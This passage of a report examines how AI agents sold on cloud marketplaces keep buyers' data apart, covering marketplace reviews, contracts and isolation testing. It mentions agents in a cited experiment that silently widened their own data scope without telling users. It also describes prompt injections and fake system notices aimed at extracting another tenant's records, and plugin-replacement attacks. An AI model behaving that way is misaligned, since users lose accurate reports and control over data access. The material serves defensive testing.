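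The number of buyers exposed depends on how the seller protects the tokens and how far the intruder gets. In a shared vault, one key decrypts every buyer's tokens, and every copy of the agent can use that key. With a separate key for each buyer, a copy of the agent can decrypt a buyer's tokens only while processing one of that buyer's invoices. The table assumes that ten copies of the agent serve the 400 buyers, invoices arrive at random during 176 working hours a month, and the intruder stays for one working hour.

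| What the intruder controls | Buyers exposed with one shared vault | Buyers exposed with separate keys |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the encrypted tokens, but no key | 0 | 0 |
| A stolen credential that can decrypt tokens | 400 | 1, if each credential covers one buyer |
| One copy of the agent, with each copy serving a fixed group of 40 buyers | 400 | Up to 40 |
| One copy of the agent, with invoices going to any copy | 400 | About 173 |
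| All ten copies of the agent | 400 | About 399 |

The last two figures come from the chance that the intruder sees at least one invoice from a given buyer. A buyer sends an average of 5.7 invoices an hour, so an intruder in all ten copies has an *e*^−5.7 chance, or about 0.3%, of missing that buyer in an hour. An intruder in one copy sees a tenth as many invoices and has about a 57% chance of missing the buyer. After eight working hours, though, that intruder would have seen tokens from about 396 buyers.

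Separate keys therefore protect well against a stolen database or a single stolen credential, but they do little against an intruder's code that runs throughout the service, as the Klue attacker's apparently did. Assigning each buyer to a fixed copy of the agent would cost the hypothetical seller almost nothing. An intruder in one copy could then reach only 40 buyers, however long the intruder stayed, unless the intruder could change the code that the seller sends to all ten copies.

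## What marketplaces check before and after an agent is listed

AWS and Microsoft examine sellers and products, but mostly for things other than how a seller stores tokens or separates its buyers' data. The furniture maker cannot see how the hypothetical seller does either for its 400 buyers, and it may assume that the marketplace operator checked before listing the agent. Google Cloud, Salesforce and ServiceNow set their own rules, so approval on one marketplace does not show what another has checked.

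### Checks on the seller

Marketplace operators first check the seller's identity. A company that wants to sell on AWS submits a registration form, accepts the terms, and supplies a bank account and a tax form, according to AWS's *SaaS product integration checklist*. AWS may ask for more information to verify who the seller is. AWS's *Document history*, the change log for its seller guide, records an extra step in the identity check in May 2024 and new permissions for handling verification evidence in June 2026.

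These checks make it harder for a thief to sell under a false name, and they give buyers a real company to deal with. But confirming that a company is genuine, as Salesloft and Klue both were, does not show how well it separates its customers' data.

### Agents that the seller hosts

AWS reviews every product and its description on submission, but it has little software to inspect when an agent is hosted, because the listing contains the agent's address while the program stays on the seller's machines. Many of AWS's rules for hosted products therefore concern the sale. Sellers must bill through the marketplace, may not collect card or bank details, and must show buyers their subscription status.

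Before the product goes live, the seller must also confirm six security items on AWS's checklist, covering the main administrator account, the credentials that programs use, logging, network boundaries, encryption and preparation for incidents. The item closest to tenant isolation requires sellers to separate public data from private data. In the hypothetical service, the furniture maker's invoices and the competitor's are both private, so the seller could meet that requirement while keeping them all in one unfiltered table.

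On 30 April 2026, AWS added a section of security policies to its guidelines for hosted products. AWS summarises them as requirements for data protection, vulnerability management and incident response. Data protection could well include keeping buyers' data separate, but the summary doesn't mention separation or any test of it. Buyers relying on the policies for this would need to check the full section.

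Rajan (2026), in *How to pass the AWS Marketplace security review*, says AWS also expects a penetration test, in which testers attack the product to find its weaknesses. The seller's report should show what the testers covered, how serious each flaw was, and that the seller has fixed the worst ones or has a dated plan to do so. Rajan works for Beagle Security, which sells such tests, and AWS's own checklist does not mention one. The article appeared about ten weeks after the new security policies, so the requirement may come from those policies.

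A penetration test could come closer to testing tenant isolation than the checklist does. Rajan recommends testing whether one user can open another user's records, but also recommends one test account for each role, such as administrator, standard user and read-only user. If all three accounts belong to the same test company, the testers won't discover whether the furniture maker can read its competitor's invoices, though they may discover that an ordinary user can do an administrator's work.

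AWS accepts hosted products wherever they run. A product that runs entirely on AWS, including its control plane, can carry a "deployed on AWS" label in search results and on its own page. Outside services that handle buyers' data must also run on AWS, so an agent that sends invoices to a model provider running elsewhere seems not to qualify.

To get the label, the seller uploads an architecture diagram for AWS to review. The diagram must show which components belong to the application plane, which belong to the control plane, and where each one runs. AWS accepts a high-level drawing and does not publish it. In such a drawing, a single box marked "database" would be correct whether the hypothetical seller kept all 400 buyers in one table or gave each buyer a separate database.

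### Agents that run in the buyer's account

AWS has more to inspect when a seller's software goes into a buyer's account. If a hosted product places container images there, the seller must scan them in Amazon's container registry, confirm that they have no critical vulnerabilities, and send AWS the proof. A machine image, a copy of a server's disk with everything installed, must pass AWS's own scanner. AWS says the scanner checks for unpatched known flaws and whether the image follows security best practices.

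AWS also bars malware and hardcoded secrets from machine images. The ban on secrets addresses one mistake sellers can easily make when buyers host the agent, which is to put the same control-plane key in every copy.

AWS also requires that the seller's templates and instructions grant the product only the access it needs, and that the seller document every AWS service and permission statement involved. The furniture maker can use this documentation to see whether the agent would get access to one folder of invoices or the whole account. This is worth checking, given how much access Datadog found that some outside integrations have.

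Sellers can also package an agent to run on AgentCore in the buyer's account. For this, AWS asks for the container image, documentation, usage examples, a support contact and prices. The container must answer requests at set addresses. AWS suggests testing it with a health check and the prompt "Hello world!", but lists no test with hostile text. AgentCore keeps sessions apart by default, so AWS requires tool servers that run on it to be stateless, meaning they do not rely on anything kept from earlier requests. AWS also advises sellers not to store sensitive data between requests.

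An image scan compares the software in a package with a list of known flaws. It could find an outdated library in the hypothetical agent, but it would miss a tool that returns the wrong tenant's invoices, because that flaw would be in the seller's own code and not on the list. This gap matters less when every buyer runs its own copy, because the account boundary separates the furniture maker from its competitor. AWS therefore inspects the software more closely when buyers are already well separated than when all 400 share one service.

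### Rules written for agents

Some of the rules for agents only establish that the product is an agent. In October 2025, AWS added a note to its guide about confirming that listed agents use reasoning models and can act autonomously. Microsoft refuses "LLM wrappers" in its Security Store, a marketplace for security products. It defines them as programs that answer a single prompt from a predefined instruction without producing a multi-step plan.

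Agents in the Security Store must also meet Microsoft's Responsible AI standards and must not contain instructions that depart from the user's intent or the agent's stated purpose. If an agent depends on the seller's systems, the seller must give reviewers a login to a test environment so they can watch the agent carry out a task.

The rule about instructions covers what the seller wrote. An agent whose instructions follow the rule may still obey a prompt injection that arrives later, for example in an invoice. A test environment is also usually separate from the live service, so a reviewer who logged in to the hypothetical seller's test environment would see none of the 400 real tenants and could not check whether the live filter keeps them apart.

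Microsoft's certification policies for its wider marketplace include a section on agents for Microsoft 365 Copilot, Copilot Chat and Agent 365. Other sections cover whether reviewers can test a product and what its publisher must attest. In *Securing AI apps and agents on Microsoft Marketplace*, Colon (2026) warns sellers that prompts, the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and connected systems all create openings for misuse, and advises them to design against misuse from the start instead of leaving it to a later check.

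### Badges and optional reviews

AWS has had a more thorough examination, the Foundational Technical Review, which sellers need for some partner programmes and their sales help. An AWS architect reviews the seller's documents and lists anything that needs fixing. AWS's *Partner Hosted Foundational Technical Review* (2025), the checklist for hosted products, has explicit rules against one way customers could reach each other's data. A seller that accesses customers' cloud accounts must use external IDs that it generates and customers cannot change. Many vendors in Praetorian's survey did not do this.

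The checklist has no comparable rules for shared databases, document indexes, agent memory or caches. Much of the evidence is also the seller's own assessment. An automated scan covers the controls that match a public security benchmark, which do not include the external-ID rules. A seller can skip most of the list if AWS staff have reviewed its architecture in the past year and no serious risks remain in the main areas. Its next review is then due 36 months after the earlier one.

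Sellers do not need AWS's Foundational Technical Review to list a product. AWS has paused the review and is working to reopen applications (*Foundational Technical Review*, 2026).

Vendor Insights, another AWS programme, gives buyers a security profile of a product. According to AWS, the seller fills in a questionnaire and can add certificates from outside auditors. Automated rules also check the settings of the seller's AWS resources and update the profile. AWS groups the results under headings such as data security, human resources and the security of staff devices. Such rules can detect an unencrypted database but not a query that lacks a tenant filter, because the query is not a setting.

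Microsoft recommends its Microsoft 365 Certification for apps that need strong governance or that read customers' data through Microsoft Graph, its interface to mail, files and calendars. To be certified, apps must satisfy controls drawn from well-known audit standards. Microsoft sometimes requires the certification before allowing an app into its own company environment. It describes the programme as a private preview for web applications sold as a service through its commercial marketplace, which is how a seller might offer the hypothetical invoice agent.

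| Check | Status | Does it test tenant isolation? |
|---|---|---|
| AWS seller registration | Mandatory | No |
| AWS security checklist for hosted products | Mandatory, confirmed by the seller | No item on separating buyers |
| AWS security policies of April 2026 | Mandatory for hosted products | AWS's summary mentions no test |
| Penetration test on AWS | Expected, according to Rajan | Only if testers use accounts at two companies |
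| AWS architecture diagram | Needed for the "deployed on AWS" label | No, and the drawing can leave it out |
| AWS image scans | Mandatory for images placed in a buyer's account | No, but the account boundary separates buyers |
| AWS Foundational Technical Review | Optional, needed for some partner programmes, paused in 2026 | Rules on external IDs only |
| AWS Vendor Insights | Optional profile | No specific test described |
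| Microsoft Security Store certification | Mandatory for agents in that store | No specific test described |
| Microsoft 365 Certification | Recommended, occasionally required | No specific test described |

AWS leaves much of the checking to buyers. Its *Integration with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* advises them to find out how an agent processes and stores their data, review how it authenticates users, and verify that it meets their regulatory requirements. The furniture maker could ask the hypothetical agent's seller about these points, but it would have few ways to check the answers.

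### Why one review covers a hosted agent poorly

Suppose AWS approves the invoice agent on a Monday. On Tuesday the seller switches to a cheaper language model. On Wednesday it adds a cache that looks up saved answers by the wording of the question alone, so the furniture maker can now receive the competitor's figures. The listing is unchanged, including the agent's address, description and price.

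Microsoft tells sellers that changes to prompts, models, configuration and safety filters can alter what an agent does, often immediately and for every tenant. It says sellers should put all such changes through an automated process that tests them before release and can reverse them. The seller runs this process, and the marketplace operator does not see the results. The model provider can also change the agent's behaviour by updating the model, even if the seller releases nothing.

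AWS says that it continuously reviews products to verify that they meet any changes to its guidelines. A new rule therefore leads to another review, but a new version of a hosted product may not. A seller has to update its architecture details when its hosting pattern changes, for instance if it moves part of the service off AWS. Neither the cheaper model nor the cache in the example would count as such a change.

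According to Clazar, once a hosted product is on sale, its seller cannot change the fulfilment method, which is how buyers receive the agent. The seller can still change everything behind the agent's address. If the hypothetical seller released an update every week, it would release 156 in the 36 months that can pass before its next technical review.

A package that buyers install is easier to control. AWS describes a container listing as a set of images and deployment templates that belong together, so the reviewer and the buyer can refer to the same files. The table compares what operators and buyers can do in each case after listing.

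| Control | Agent installed by the buyer | Agent hosted by the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | Buyer keeps the reviewed package until it chooses another | Buyer has no package to pin |
| Signed release | Buyer can confirm that the package came from the seller unaltered | Only the seller can check the signature |
| Renewed review | Operator can examine each new package | Operator has to learn of the change or repeat its tests |
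| Continuous scanning | Operator can rescan stored images for newly discovered flaws | Operator can test from outside but cannot scan the code without access |
| Suspension | Stops new installations, while existing copies can keep running | Stops new subscriptions, while the service can keep running |
| Removal | Installed copies stay until buyers delete them | Data and tokens stay with the seller until somebody deletes or revokes them |

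### Pinned versions and the Plugin4Shell flaw

Pinning looks like the best of these controls for installed software because it guarantees that buyers run the code somebody reviewed, though that guarantee depends on the program that installs the code. In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* described a way around pinning in four widely used coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. All four can install plugins, small add-ons that give an agent new functions.

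Developers usually keep a plugin's code in Git, a system that labels each saved version with a fingerprint computed from its contents. A marketplace can review one version and record its fingerprint, and agents should then install only that version. The four agents requested the recorded version but did not check that they had received it. Anyone who controlled the repository where the plugin's code was stored could make the request return different code. The agent installed the replacement automatically, and the marketplace's records still looked correct.

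According to AIR, a marketplace cannot fully fix this, because the agent determines which code the fingerprint leads to. The marketplace could accept plugins only from code-hosting sites that block the main version of the trick, but this would exclude sites that the agents officially support and would not stop the variant that affects Gemini CLI. AIR therefore tells users to update their agents.

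AIR sells a marketplace and a filter for plugins and says its customers were not affected, so it has a commercial reason to stress the weaknesses of others. It also overstates the novelty of Plugin4Shell by calling it the first supply-chain vulnerability for AI agents, since GitGuardian had found the flaw in Smithery's build system more than a year earlier. Neither claim affects the technical point that a pin does not work if the installer never compares what it received with what it requested.

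Plugin4Shell affects programs on an employee's computer, while the hypothetical invoice agent runs on a server. The flaw could still expose buyers' data through the seller's engineers, because a plugin has the same access as the person who runs the coding agent. If an engineer could open the production database, a replaced plugin on that engineer's laptop could also open it and read all 400 buyers' records.

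Attackers can sometimes compromise an add-on without bypassing a pin. AIR reports that 925 agent skills, another kind of add-on, could be taken over through their repositories, which affected 134,000 agents. A working pin would protect users who already had a good version. Someone still has to review each new version before moving the pin, and users don't get its security fixes until then.

With a signed release, the seller signs each package with a private key, and the buyer's software checks the signature before installing the package. This check detects packages altered in transit. It does not help if an attacker can tamper with the seller's build process, as the Klue attacker might have been able to, because the seller's own system would then sign the malicious code.

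### What scanning can find

Unchanged software can become unsafe when researchers discover a flaw in it. The number of serious known flaws in Datadog's data rose sharply during 2026, so an image that passed a scan in February could easily fail in November. AWS therefore scans listed products regularly. When it finds a problem that could affect customers, it notifies the seller and allows a grace period for updating the listing and removing the affected versions. AWS sends one of the notices to the email address of the seller's main account, so someone at the company has to check that inbox.

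These scans look for flaws that are already public. To find new ones, a reviewer has to read the seller's code, and language models now make this possible on a large scale. Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, report on a sweep of more than 19,000 open-source tool-server repositories by the security company Trend Micro. They did it in four steps:

1. An agent built on Google's Gemini read the code and reported 17,558 vulnerabilities.
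2. A second agent with the same model removed the obvious mistakes, which left just over 15,000.
3. A third agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, checked a random sample of 2,287 of these and kept 438.
4. The researchers examined the 438 by hand and confirmed that attackers could exploit 93.

From this they estimate that 600 to 1,650 of the repositories (3.1% to 8.6%) contain an exploitable vulnerability. The upper figure allows for real flaws that the third agent may have rejected.

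The 93 confirmed cases are 4.1% of the sampled reports, but Oliveira and Fiser apply that percentage to repositories instead. Applying it to the 15,000 reports from which the sample came gives about 610 exploitable flaws, or about 1,000 if the third agent missed two in five. Since one repository can contain several flaws, the true share of vulnerable repositories is probably near or below the bottom of the published range, unless the first two steps missed many flaws. Even 3% of repositories would be nearly 600 programs that anyone can download and connect to an agent.

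The most common confirmed flaw was SQL injection, at 26%. In a pooled service, it could let one buyer's request return every buyer's records if the tool server's database login can read all of them. Of the confirmed flaws, 22.5% let an attacker run commands on the server, 19% gave access to files outside the intended folder, and 7.5% allowed a login check to be bypassed.

Oliveira and Fiser did not count missing login or permission checks as vulnerabilities, because most tool servers are known to lack them. That exclusion is reasonable for a program that one person runs on a laptop, but on a server shared by 400 companies, a missing permission check exposes one company's data to another. Their sweep may therefore be little help in estimating how often that happens.

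The results also show the limits of automated review. Of the 438 reports that passed three rounds of checking by AI, about four in five were not exploitable vulnerabilities. In more than half of the 438 reports, the agent had overlooked the context, for example by reporting that an attacker could write to a database when the program already allowed every user to do so. A marketplace that blocked listings because of such reports would turn away many sound products. Newer models would probably do better than Haiku 4.5, but an operator would still need people to judge the difficult cases.

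### Open registries and reviewed marketplaces

The sweep covered public code on GitHub, much of it perhaps rarely used, so its percentages do not apply to products on AWS or Microsoft's marketplace. An open registry generally lets anyone with an account publish a program, often with no contract between the publisher and the people who use it. AIR says it got its own malicious skill into a trusted marketplace, where it became popular and gave AIR control of more than 26,000 agents.

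A commercial marketplace that reviews products also gives buyers an identified seller, a contract and an operator that can act against a product. AWS, for instance, allows sellers to use information about subscribers only to support and deliver their products or to calculate their own sales figures, unless the subscriber agrees to more in writing. A seller that showed the furniture maker's invoices to its competitor would presumably breach that term. The term does not prevent such an exposure, but it gives AWS grounds to act once it knows about it.

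One advantage of open registries is that outsiders can read the code. Oliveira and Fiser could search 19,000 repositories without asking permission. Nobody could do the same with hosted agents on a commercial marketplace, because the code is private and buyers have only the agent's address.

An agent listed on a marketplace can also rely on tools from a registry. The hypothetical seller might use an open-source tool server from a registry to search its buyers' invoices. The marketplace would list only the invoice agent, so the furniture maker would depend on a program it had never heard of and no marketplace had reviewed.

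### Suspension and removal

If a product no longer meets the guidelines, AWS may require the seller to update it and may close it to new subscribers in the meantime. This protects future buyers, but in the hypothetical case the companies whose data is at risk are the 400 existing subscribers, and they would keep using the agent.

AWS's seller terms, last updated on 30 September 2026, give it broader powers. AWS may review or test any product at any time, including for security, and may remove a product from the marketplace for any reason. It can also bar a seller with 30 days' written notice. The seller must then normally keep serving existing subscribers for at least 90 more days, on terms no worse than before.

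The 90 days make sense in a commercial dispute, because companies that pay their suppliers through the invoice agent need time to find a replacement. After a security failure, the same period could prolong the danger, since the hypothetical agent would process another 1.2 million invoices in that time. AWS can avoid this because its terms allow it to end subscribers' use of the product sooner.

However, ending a subscription does not delete buyers' data from the seller's database, and the seller's tokens for accessing buyers' mail and ledgers keep working until somebody revokes them. Salesforce could disable Klue's integration because it also ran the system that held the customers' records. The operator of a general cloud marketplace usually can't control access to a buyer's accounting system in this way. In an emergency, the operator may help most by using its subscriber list to tell every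 buyer at once to disconnect the agent.

### How strict should review be?

Speed is the main argument for lighter review. Tackle's *Powering Day 1 Partner Success with AI Agent and Tools in AWS Marketplace* reports that the first sellers in AWS's agent category, including Asana, had listings reviewed and ready within hours. Tackle sells software for managing such listings and presents this as a success. Rajan expects a first security review on AWS to take two to four weeks. If every update to a hosted agent had to wait that long, a seller that discovered a leak between buyers would have to leave it open or shut down the service until the fix was approved.

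AWS would also have to review about 177,000 versions a year if each of the roughly 3,400 agents and tools reported on its marketplace changed once a week. The delays and paperwork would be hardest on small sellers. The hypothetical seller might have to take an engineer off fixing its tenant filter to describe that filter in a questionnaire, while a company the size of Salesforce has staff for such tasks.

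The label "deployed on AWS" describes where a product runs, but a buyer could take it to mean that AWS had checked the product's security. Buyers who trust such a label too much may ask the seller fewer questions than they would without it.

Asana's listing illustrates the case for stricter review. In July 2025, Asana launched its tool server in AWS's new category. The server had returned to service only a month earlier, after the flaw that could have exposed customers' data to one another. Tackle does not say what the reviewers examined, but a review that takes hours is unlikely to include a serious attempt to get one customer's data from another customer's account.

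Individual buyers are badly placed to make that attempt. If each of the hypothetical agent's 400 buyers spent ten hours questioning the seller, together they would spend 4,000 hours asking much the same questions, and none of them could look inside the service. Many would not try, because AWS now sells some products to anyone with an email address and a credit card, so its buyers include companies too small to have security staff.

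The strongest objections to strict review apply to approving every version in advance. They apply much less to a narrow test that the operator repeats without warning while the product is on sale. An operator could keep two subscriptions to each agent under different company names and regularly try to reach one company's records from the other. AWS's terms already permit such testing, and it would not delay releases or require paperwork from the seller. It would miss some leaks, such as those that appear only under heavy use. The operator could publish the date of the last successful test in the listing so buyers would know how old the result was.

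## How isolation can be tested, and who answers for a failure

Both the seller and a marketplace operator can test isolation with two accounts, but the seller can test more thoroughly because it can also read the server's logs. A buyer sees only the agent's answers and may need the seller's permission to test.

### A test with two invented companies

For the hypothetical invoice agent, the seller could proceed as follows:

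1. Sign up two invented companies, Alder and Birch, through the ordinary purchase process, so that the service treats them like any other tenants.
2. Give Alder marker records that exist nowhere else, such as an invoice for $48,213.77 from a made-up supplier called Quillmarsh Timber.
3. Ask for Alder's invoices while logged in as Alder, and for Birch's while logged in as Birch.
4. As Birch, ask ordinary questions that Alder's records would answer best. Then try to get those records deliberately, with a direct request, a plausible business reason, a fake system notice and an instruction hidden in one of Birch's own invoices.
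5. Search everything the tools returned to Birch's sessions for Alder's markers.

Step 3 prevents a false pass by a server that leaks nothing only because it returns nothing to anyone. Baig and colleagues ran similar controls on the hotel system. They also found that earlier versions of some of their checks could not fail, because they recorded the same verdict whatever the query returned. A seller can catch this mistake by switching off the tenant filter in a copy of the service and checking that the test then reports leaks.

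Testers have to judge the result from the server's logs because the agent might retrieve Alder's invoice and leave it out of its answer. In the hotel experiment, the agents that changed their own scope never told the user. The logs also need to record who owns each returned record. Baig and colleagues' audit trail lists the tables a query touched but not the filter it applied, so a query for the wrong hotel within an account looks normal. Counting the agent's attempts separately from its successes also helps, because a trial in which the agent never requested Alder's data provides evidence about the model but doesn't test the filter.

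The same markers work for the other places where data can cross. To test memory, the seller tells the agent as Alder that Quillmarsh gives a 3.7% discount, waits for the agent to save its notes, and then asks about discounts as Birch. The agent may have reworded the note, so the seller should search for the figure as well as the name. To test a cache of finished answers, both companies ask the same question word for word, Alder first. To test the model provider's cache, both send the same long text, and the seller checks how many tokens the provider reports as cached for Birch. The seller should also search Birch's activity page and support exports for Alder's markers.

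Some faults, such as a reused database connection that keeps the previous tenant's setting, may appear only when the service is busy. The seller should therefore send hundreds of Alder and Birch requests at once, include some that fail halfway, and check every response for the other company's markers.

### The cross-tenant leakage rate

*Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture*, from January 2026, contains a formula for turning such results into a number, the cross-tenant leakage rate (CTLR). For an attacking tenant *a* and a victim *v*, it is

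CTLR(*a* → *v*) = requests by *a* that revealed *v*'s data / all requests by *a* for *v*'s data

The rate for the whole system is the average over every such pair. A rate of 0 means that no request in the test revealed anything.

The researchers simulated one company with three departments as tenants. Human resources held salary records, finance held budget plans, and research held notes on algorithms. Each department had its own copy of the model. The attackers asked one department's model for another's secrets, such as what employees in human resources earn, and got none. The researchers don't give the number of prompts, so readers can't calculate how strong this evidence is. The result is also unsurprising, since a model with no connection to the salary records can't reveal them. A pooled agent with one index for 400 buyers would be a much harder test.

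Data leaked from the systems around the models. The researchers broke into a department's document database in 2 of 35 attempts with guessed or leaked passwords, and 2 of 20 log entries visible to a tenant contained leaked material. The reported defence rate of 92% combines these two tests, and the result of the first depends heavily on which passwords the researchers chose.

*Burn-After-Use* also covers software that deletes a session's documents and conversation when the session ends. The reported success rate is 76.75% over 72 tests, but one of its four components is an assumption that screenshots could capture half of what appears on screen. In the other three, deletion worked in 61 of 70 tests, or 87%. Crashes left files on the user's computer in 3 of 30 tests, network or server failures left data behind in 4 of 30, and the deletion timer failed in 2 of 10. The app sent its deletion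 request to the server only once, so a dropped connection could leave the data there. Sellers that test deletion should include deliberate interruptions in their tests.

Two published leakage rates may not be comparable. Arceo and Narsing define leakage rate as the share of searches that return at least one forbidden chunk, whether or not the model repeats it. An agent that retrieves the competitor's letter and ignores it would count as leaking under their definition, but not under the one in *Burn-After-Use*. Arceo and Narsing's definition is the better measure of tenant isolation, because the agent has already read data it should not have been able to reach.

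An average can also hide a serious leak. The hypothetical service has 400 × 399 = 159,600 pairs of attacker and victim. If one pair leaked on every request and the rest never did, the average leak rate across pairs would be about 0.0006%. The seller should also report the leak rate for the worst pair, and should test tenants with unusual settings as well as two newly created ones.

### What a clean result proves

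Suppose that a fraction *p* of requests leak. The chance that *n* independent trials all come out clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean run is the solution to

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the leak rate. After 3,000 clean trials, the rate could still be 0.1%, or 1,000 leaks in a million requests. For the hypothetical agent, with 400,000 invoices a month, that would allow 400 leaks a month. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 3 million clean trials.

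Arceo and Narsing found no leaks in 300 searches and 90 prompt injections, but by this rule the leak rates could still be as high as 1% and 3.3%, respectively. Those bounds don't account for what is known about how the check works, and its code is a better reason for confidence than the 300 clean searches.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the requests the service will receive. If a filter always gives the same result for the same question, sending that question 3,000 times is little better than sending it once. An attacker who adapts breaks the assumption more dangerously, because they can reword the request after each refusal and keep whatever seemed to help. If one wording in ten million gets through, random tests will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can reuse it.

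Structural checks help here because they examine whether a leak is possible instead of how often one happens. Baig and colleagues used several:

- **Schema inspection.** Besides confirming that the protected tools had no argument for naming a hotel, they ran 27 cases through both of their test interfaces to check that each enforced the same rules.
- **Permission analysis.** They traced every tool's route to the database in the code. A full analysis would also list each identity that can read a table, index, log or encryption key.
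- **Attempts to bypass the filter.** They added four conditions designed to widen a query, including one that is true for every row. All four queries returned only the permitted hotel's records.
- **Comparison with the live database.** On every test run, 84 checks compare the program's description of the tables with the tables themselves. Before these checks existed, three settings were wrong, and one of them made the server return deleted records.

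These checks cover only the routes someone thought to examine, in the version tested. Neither these checks nor a search for markers would detect timing leaks from shared model caches, which Arceo and Narsing explicitly exclude from their threat model. A seller needs both kinds of test and should repeat them when the model, tools or storage change.

### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 add

Many buyers ask for an audit report instead of test results. A SOC 2 report gives an independent accountant's opinion of a company's controls. It always covers security, and the company can add confidentiality, privacy and other subjects. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that a company has a working system for managing security risks, within a scope the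 company defines.

Neither requires a test in which one customer tries to read another's data. A SOC 2 auditor tests the controls the company has described. If the hypothetical seller lists its database filter as a control, the auditor will probably ask for evidence that the filter works. If it lists only staff background checks, access reviews and backups, the report can show no problems even though no one checked the filter.

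The details of a Type II report are therefore more useful than the opinion at the front. The furniture maker should check whether the report covers the agent or only an older product, whether it mentions the document index and the agent's memory, and how the auditor tested them. Companies often exclude their suppliers' controls from the report, so it may not cover the model provider. An ISO certificate contains much less detail, so a buyer should also ask for the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the company has chosen.

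AWS draws on these reports for its Vendor Insights profiles, so a buyer who has read both may have seen the same evidence twice.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security guidance, includes leaks between tenants that share a vector database in its list of the main risks in language-model applications. Its 2026 list for agents covers misused permissions and poisoned memory. A buyer could ask for a penetration test based on these entries, but a seller can't be certified against them because they only describe risks.

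### What the standard contract promises

If the competitor receives the furniture maker's invoices, the furniture maker's claim is against the small company that sold the agent. AWS is not a party to contracts between buyers and sellers, and Microsoft's *Standard contract* contains a similar exclusion. Microsoft also tells sellers that certifying an offer does not make Microsoft responsible for it. AWS has the right to test products but does not promise buyers that it will.

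Many sellers use AWS's standard contract by default. Its November 2023 version requires the seller of a hosted product to protect buyers' data with safeguards that match industry practice (AWS, 2023). The contract has no specific rule about separating customers, but the seller must also follow any security practices in its product listing or documentation. If the hypothetical seller wrote there that each query uses a credential limited to one customer, the furniture maker could hold the seller to that.

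The same contract forbids buyers from running penetration, vulnerability or any other security tests on a hosted product. The furniture maker would therefore need written permission even to run a test using two subscriptions of its own. The ban has a reasonable purpose, because a careless test could disrupt the other 399 buyers or expose their data. But buyers must then rely on the seller's test results, which the contract does not require the seller to share. By contrast, Amazon's own suppliers must give it their penetration-test results on request.

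If a security breach results from the seller's failure to meet its obligations, the contract limits the seller's liability to three times the buyer's fees for the previous 12 months. If each of the hypothetical seller's 400 buyers pays $6,000 a year, each could recover up to $18,000, for a total of up to $7.2 million. The contract requires only $2 million of cyber insurance, or $5,000 per buyer if all of them claimed at once. The seller may also self-insure, in which case buyers could be limited to whatever the company can pay from its own funds.

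The cap covers fines, investigations, legal advice, notifications and claims by outsiders. But the furniture maker's most likely loss is the profit it would lose if the competitor learned its prices and won a customer. That would probably count as indirect damage, which the contract generally excludes. An exception for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and fraud might help, but those are hard to prove without the seller's records.

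The seller remains liable for its subcontractors and must identify them on request. A buyer could therefore learn, before a breach, that the seller uses a company such as Airbyte. Buyers with stricter needs can also ask for the Enhanced Security Addendum that AWS offers with its standard contract.

### Personal data and notification times

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds duties when the exposed records contain personal data, such as the names and telephone numbers on invoices. The buyer is normally the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and the seller is a processor, which handles it for the buyer. A processor must follow the buyer's documented instructions, secure the data appropriately, regularly test that security, impose the same duties on its own suppliers, and help the buyer show compliance. A leak caused by a missing tenant filter could well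 breach the security duty.

The GDPR protects a price for oak boards only if the price relates to an identifiable person. If only company prices leaked, the furniture maker would have to rely mainly on its contract and on trade-secret law.

A processor must tell the controller about a personal-data breach without undue delay. The controller normally has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. European regulators generally treat the controller as aware once the processor has informed it, so a slow seller doesn't use up the buyer's 72 hours, but it can delay any warning to the people whose data was exposed. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and limiting the duty to high-risk breaches, so buyers should check which deadline applies.

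The data-processing terms attached to AWS's standard contract call for notice "without undue delay" but set no number of hours. They also define a breach mainly as a confirmed incident. A flaw like Asana's, where customers' data might have been visible but nobody had shown that anyone saw it, could fall outside that definition, although the law might still require reporting it. Microsoft (2023) more broadly requires sellers to report incidents that could affect customers, but the reports go to Microsoft's support team. The furniture maker could ask for a clause requiring notice within, say, 24 hours of discovering a possible exposure.

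### Who holds the logs

After an exposure, the furniture maker would want to know which of its invoices the competitor received. That information is in the seller's logs, and possibly in those of its cloud platform and model provider. AWS's standard contract gives buyers a right to see their own data in the product, which seems to include invoice text stored in a trace. The contract classes records of the service's use, performance and security separately as "System Data", and gives buyers no general right to see them. A record that one tenant's session opened another tenant's file would probably count as System Data.

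The buyer's audit right covers only the processing of personal data and requires 60 days' written notice. By the time of the audit, a seller that deletes detailed logs after 30 days would have deleted those that recorded the exposure. The seller also can't simply hand over its logs, because they contain other buyers' confidential information. A better clause would require the seller to preserve the relevant entries as soon as it suspects an exposure, and to list which of the buyer's records left the buyer's tenant and when, with the other customer's name removed if necessary.

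### Questions for a buyer to ask

A small buyer may not be able to change the contract, but it can ask for evidence before connecting its mail and ledger.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Which parts of the service do we share with other customers? | A diagram that shows the database, document index, memory, caches, logs and credential store |
| Can the model choose whose data a tool returns? | The tools' argument lists, and a log of the server refusing a call that names another customer |
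| What happens if a programmer forgets the tenant filter? | The database's access rules, and the result of a query sent without the filter |
| When did you last try to read one customer's data from another's account? | A dated report with the versions tested, the number and kinds of trials, and the controls that should have succeeded |
| Does your SOC 2 report cover this agent? | The system description and the auditor's tests, as well as the opinion |
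| How soon will you tell us about a possible exposure? | A contract clause with a number of hours that includes unconfirmed cases |
| Could you tell us which of our records another customer received? | A sample log entry from two test tenants, and the period for which you keep such entries |
| Could you pay if every customer were affected? | An insurance certificate, compared with the liability cap multiplied by the number of customers |
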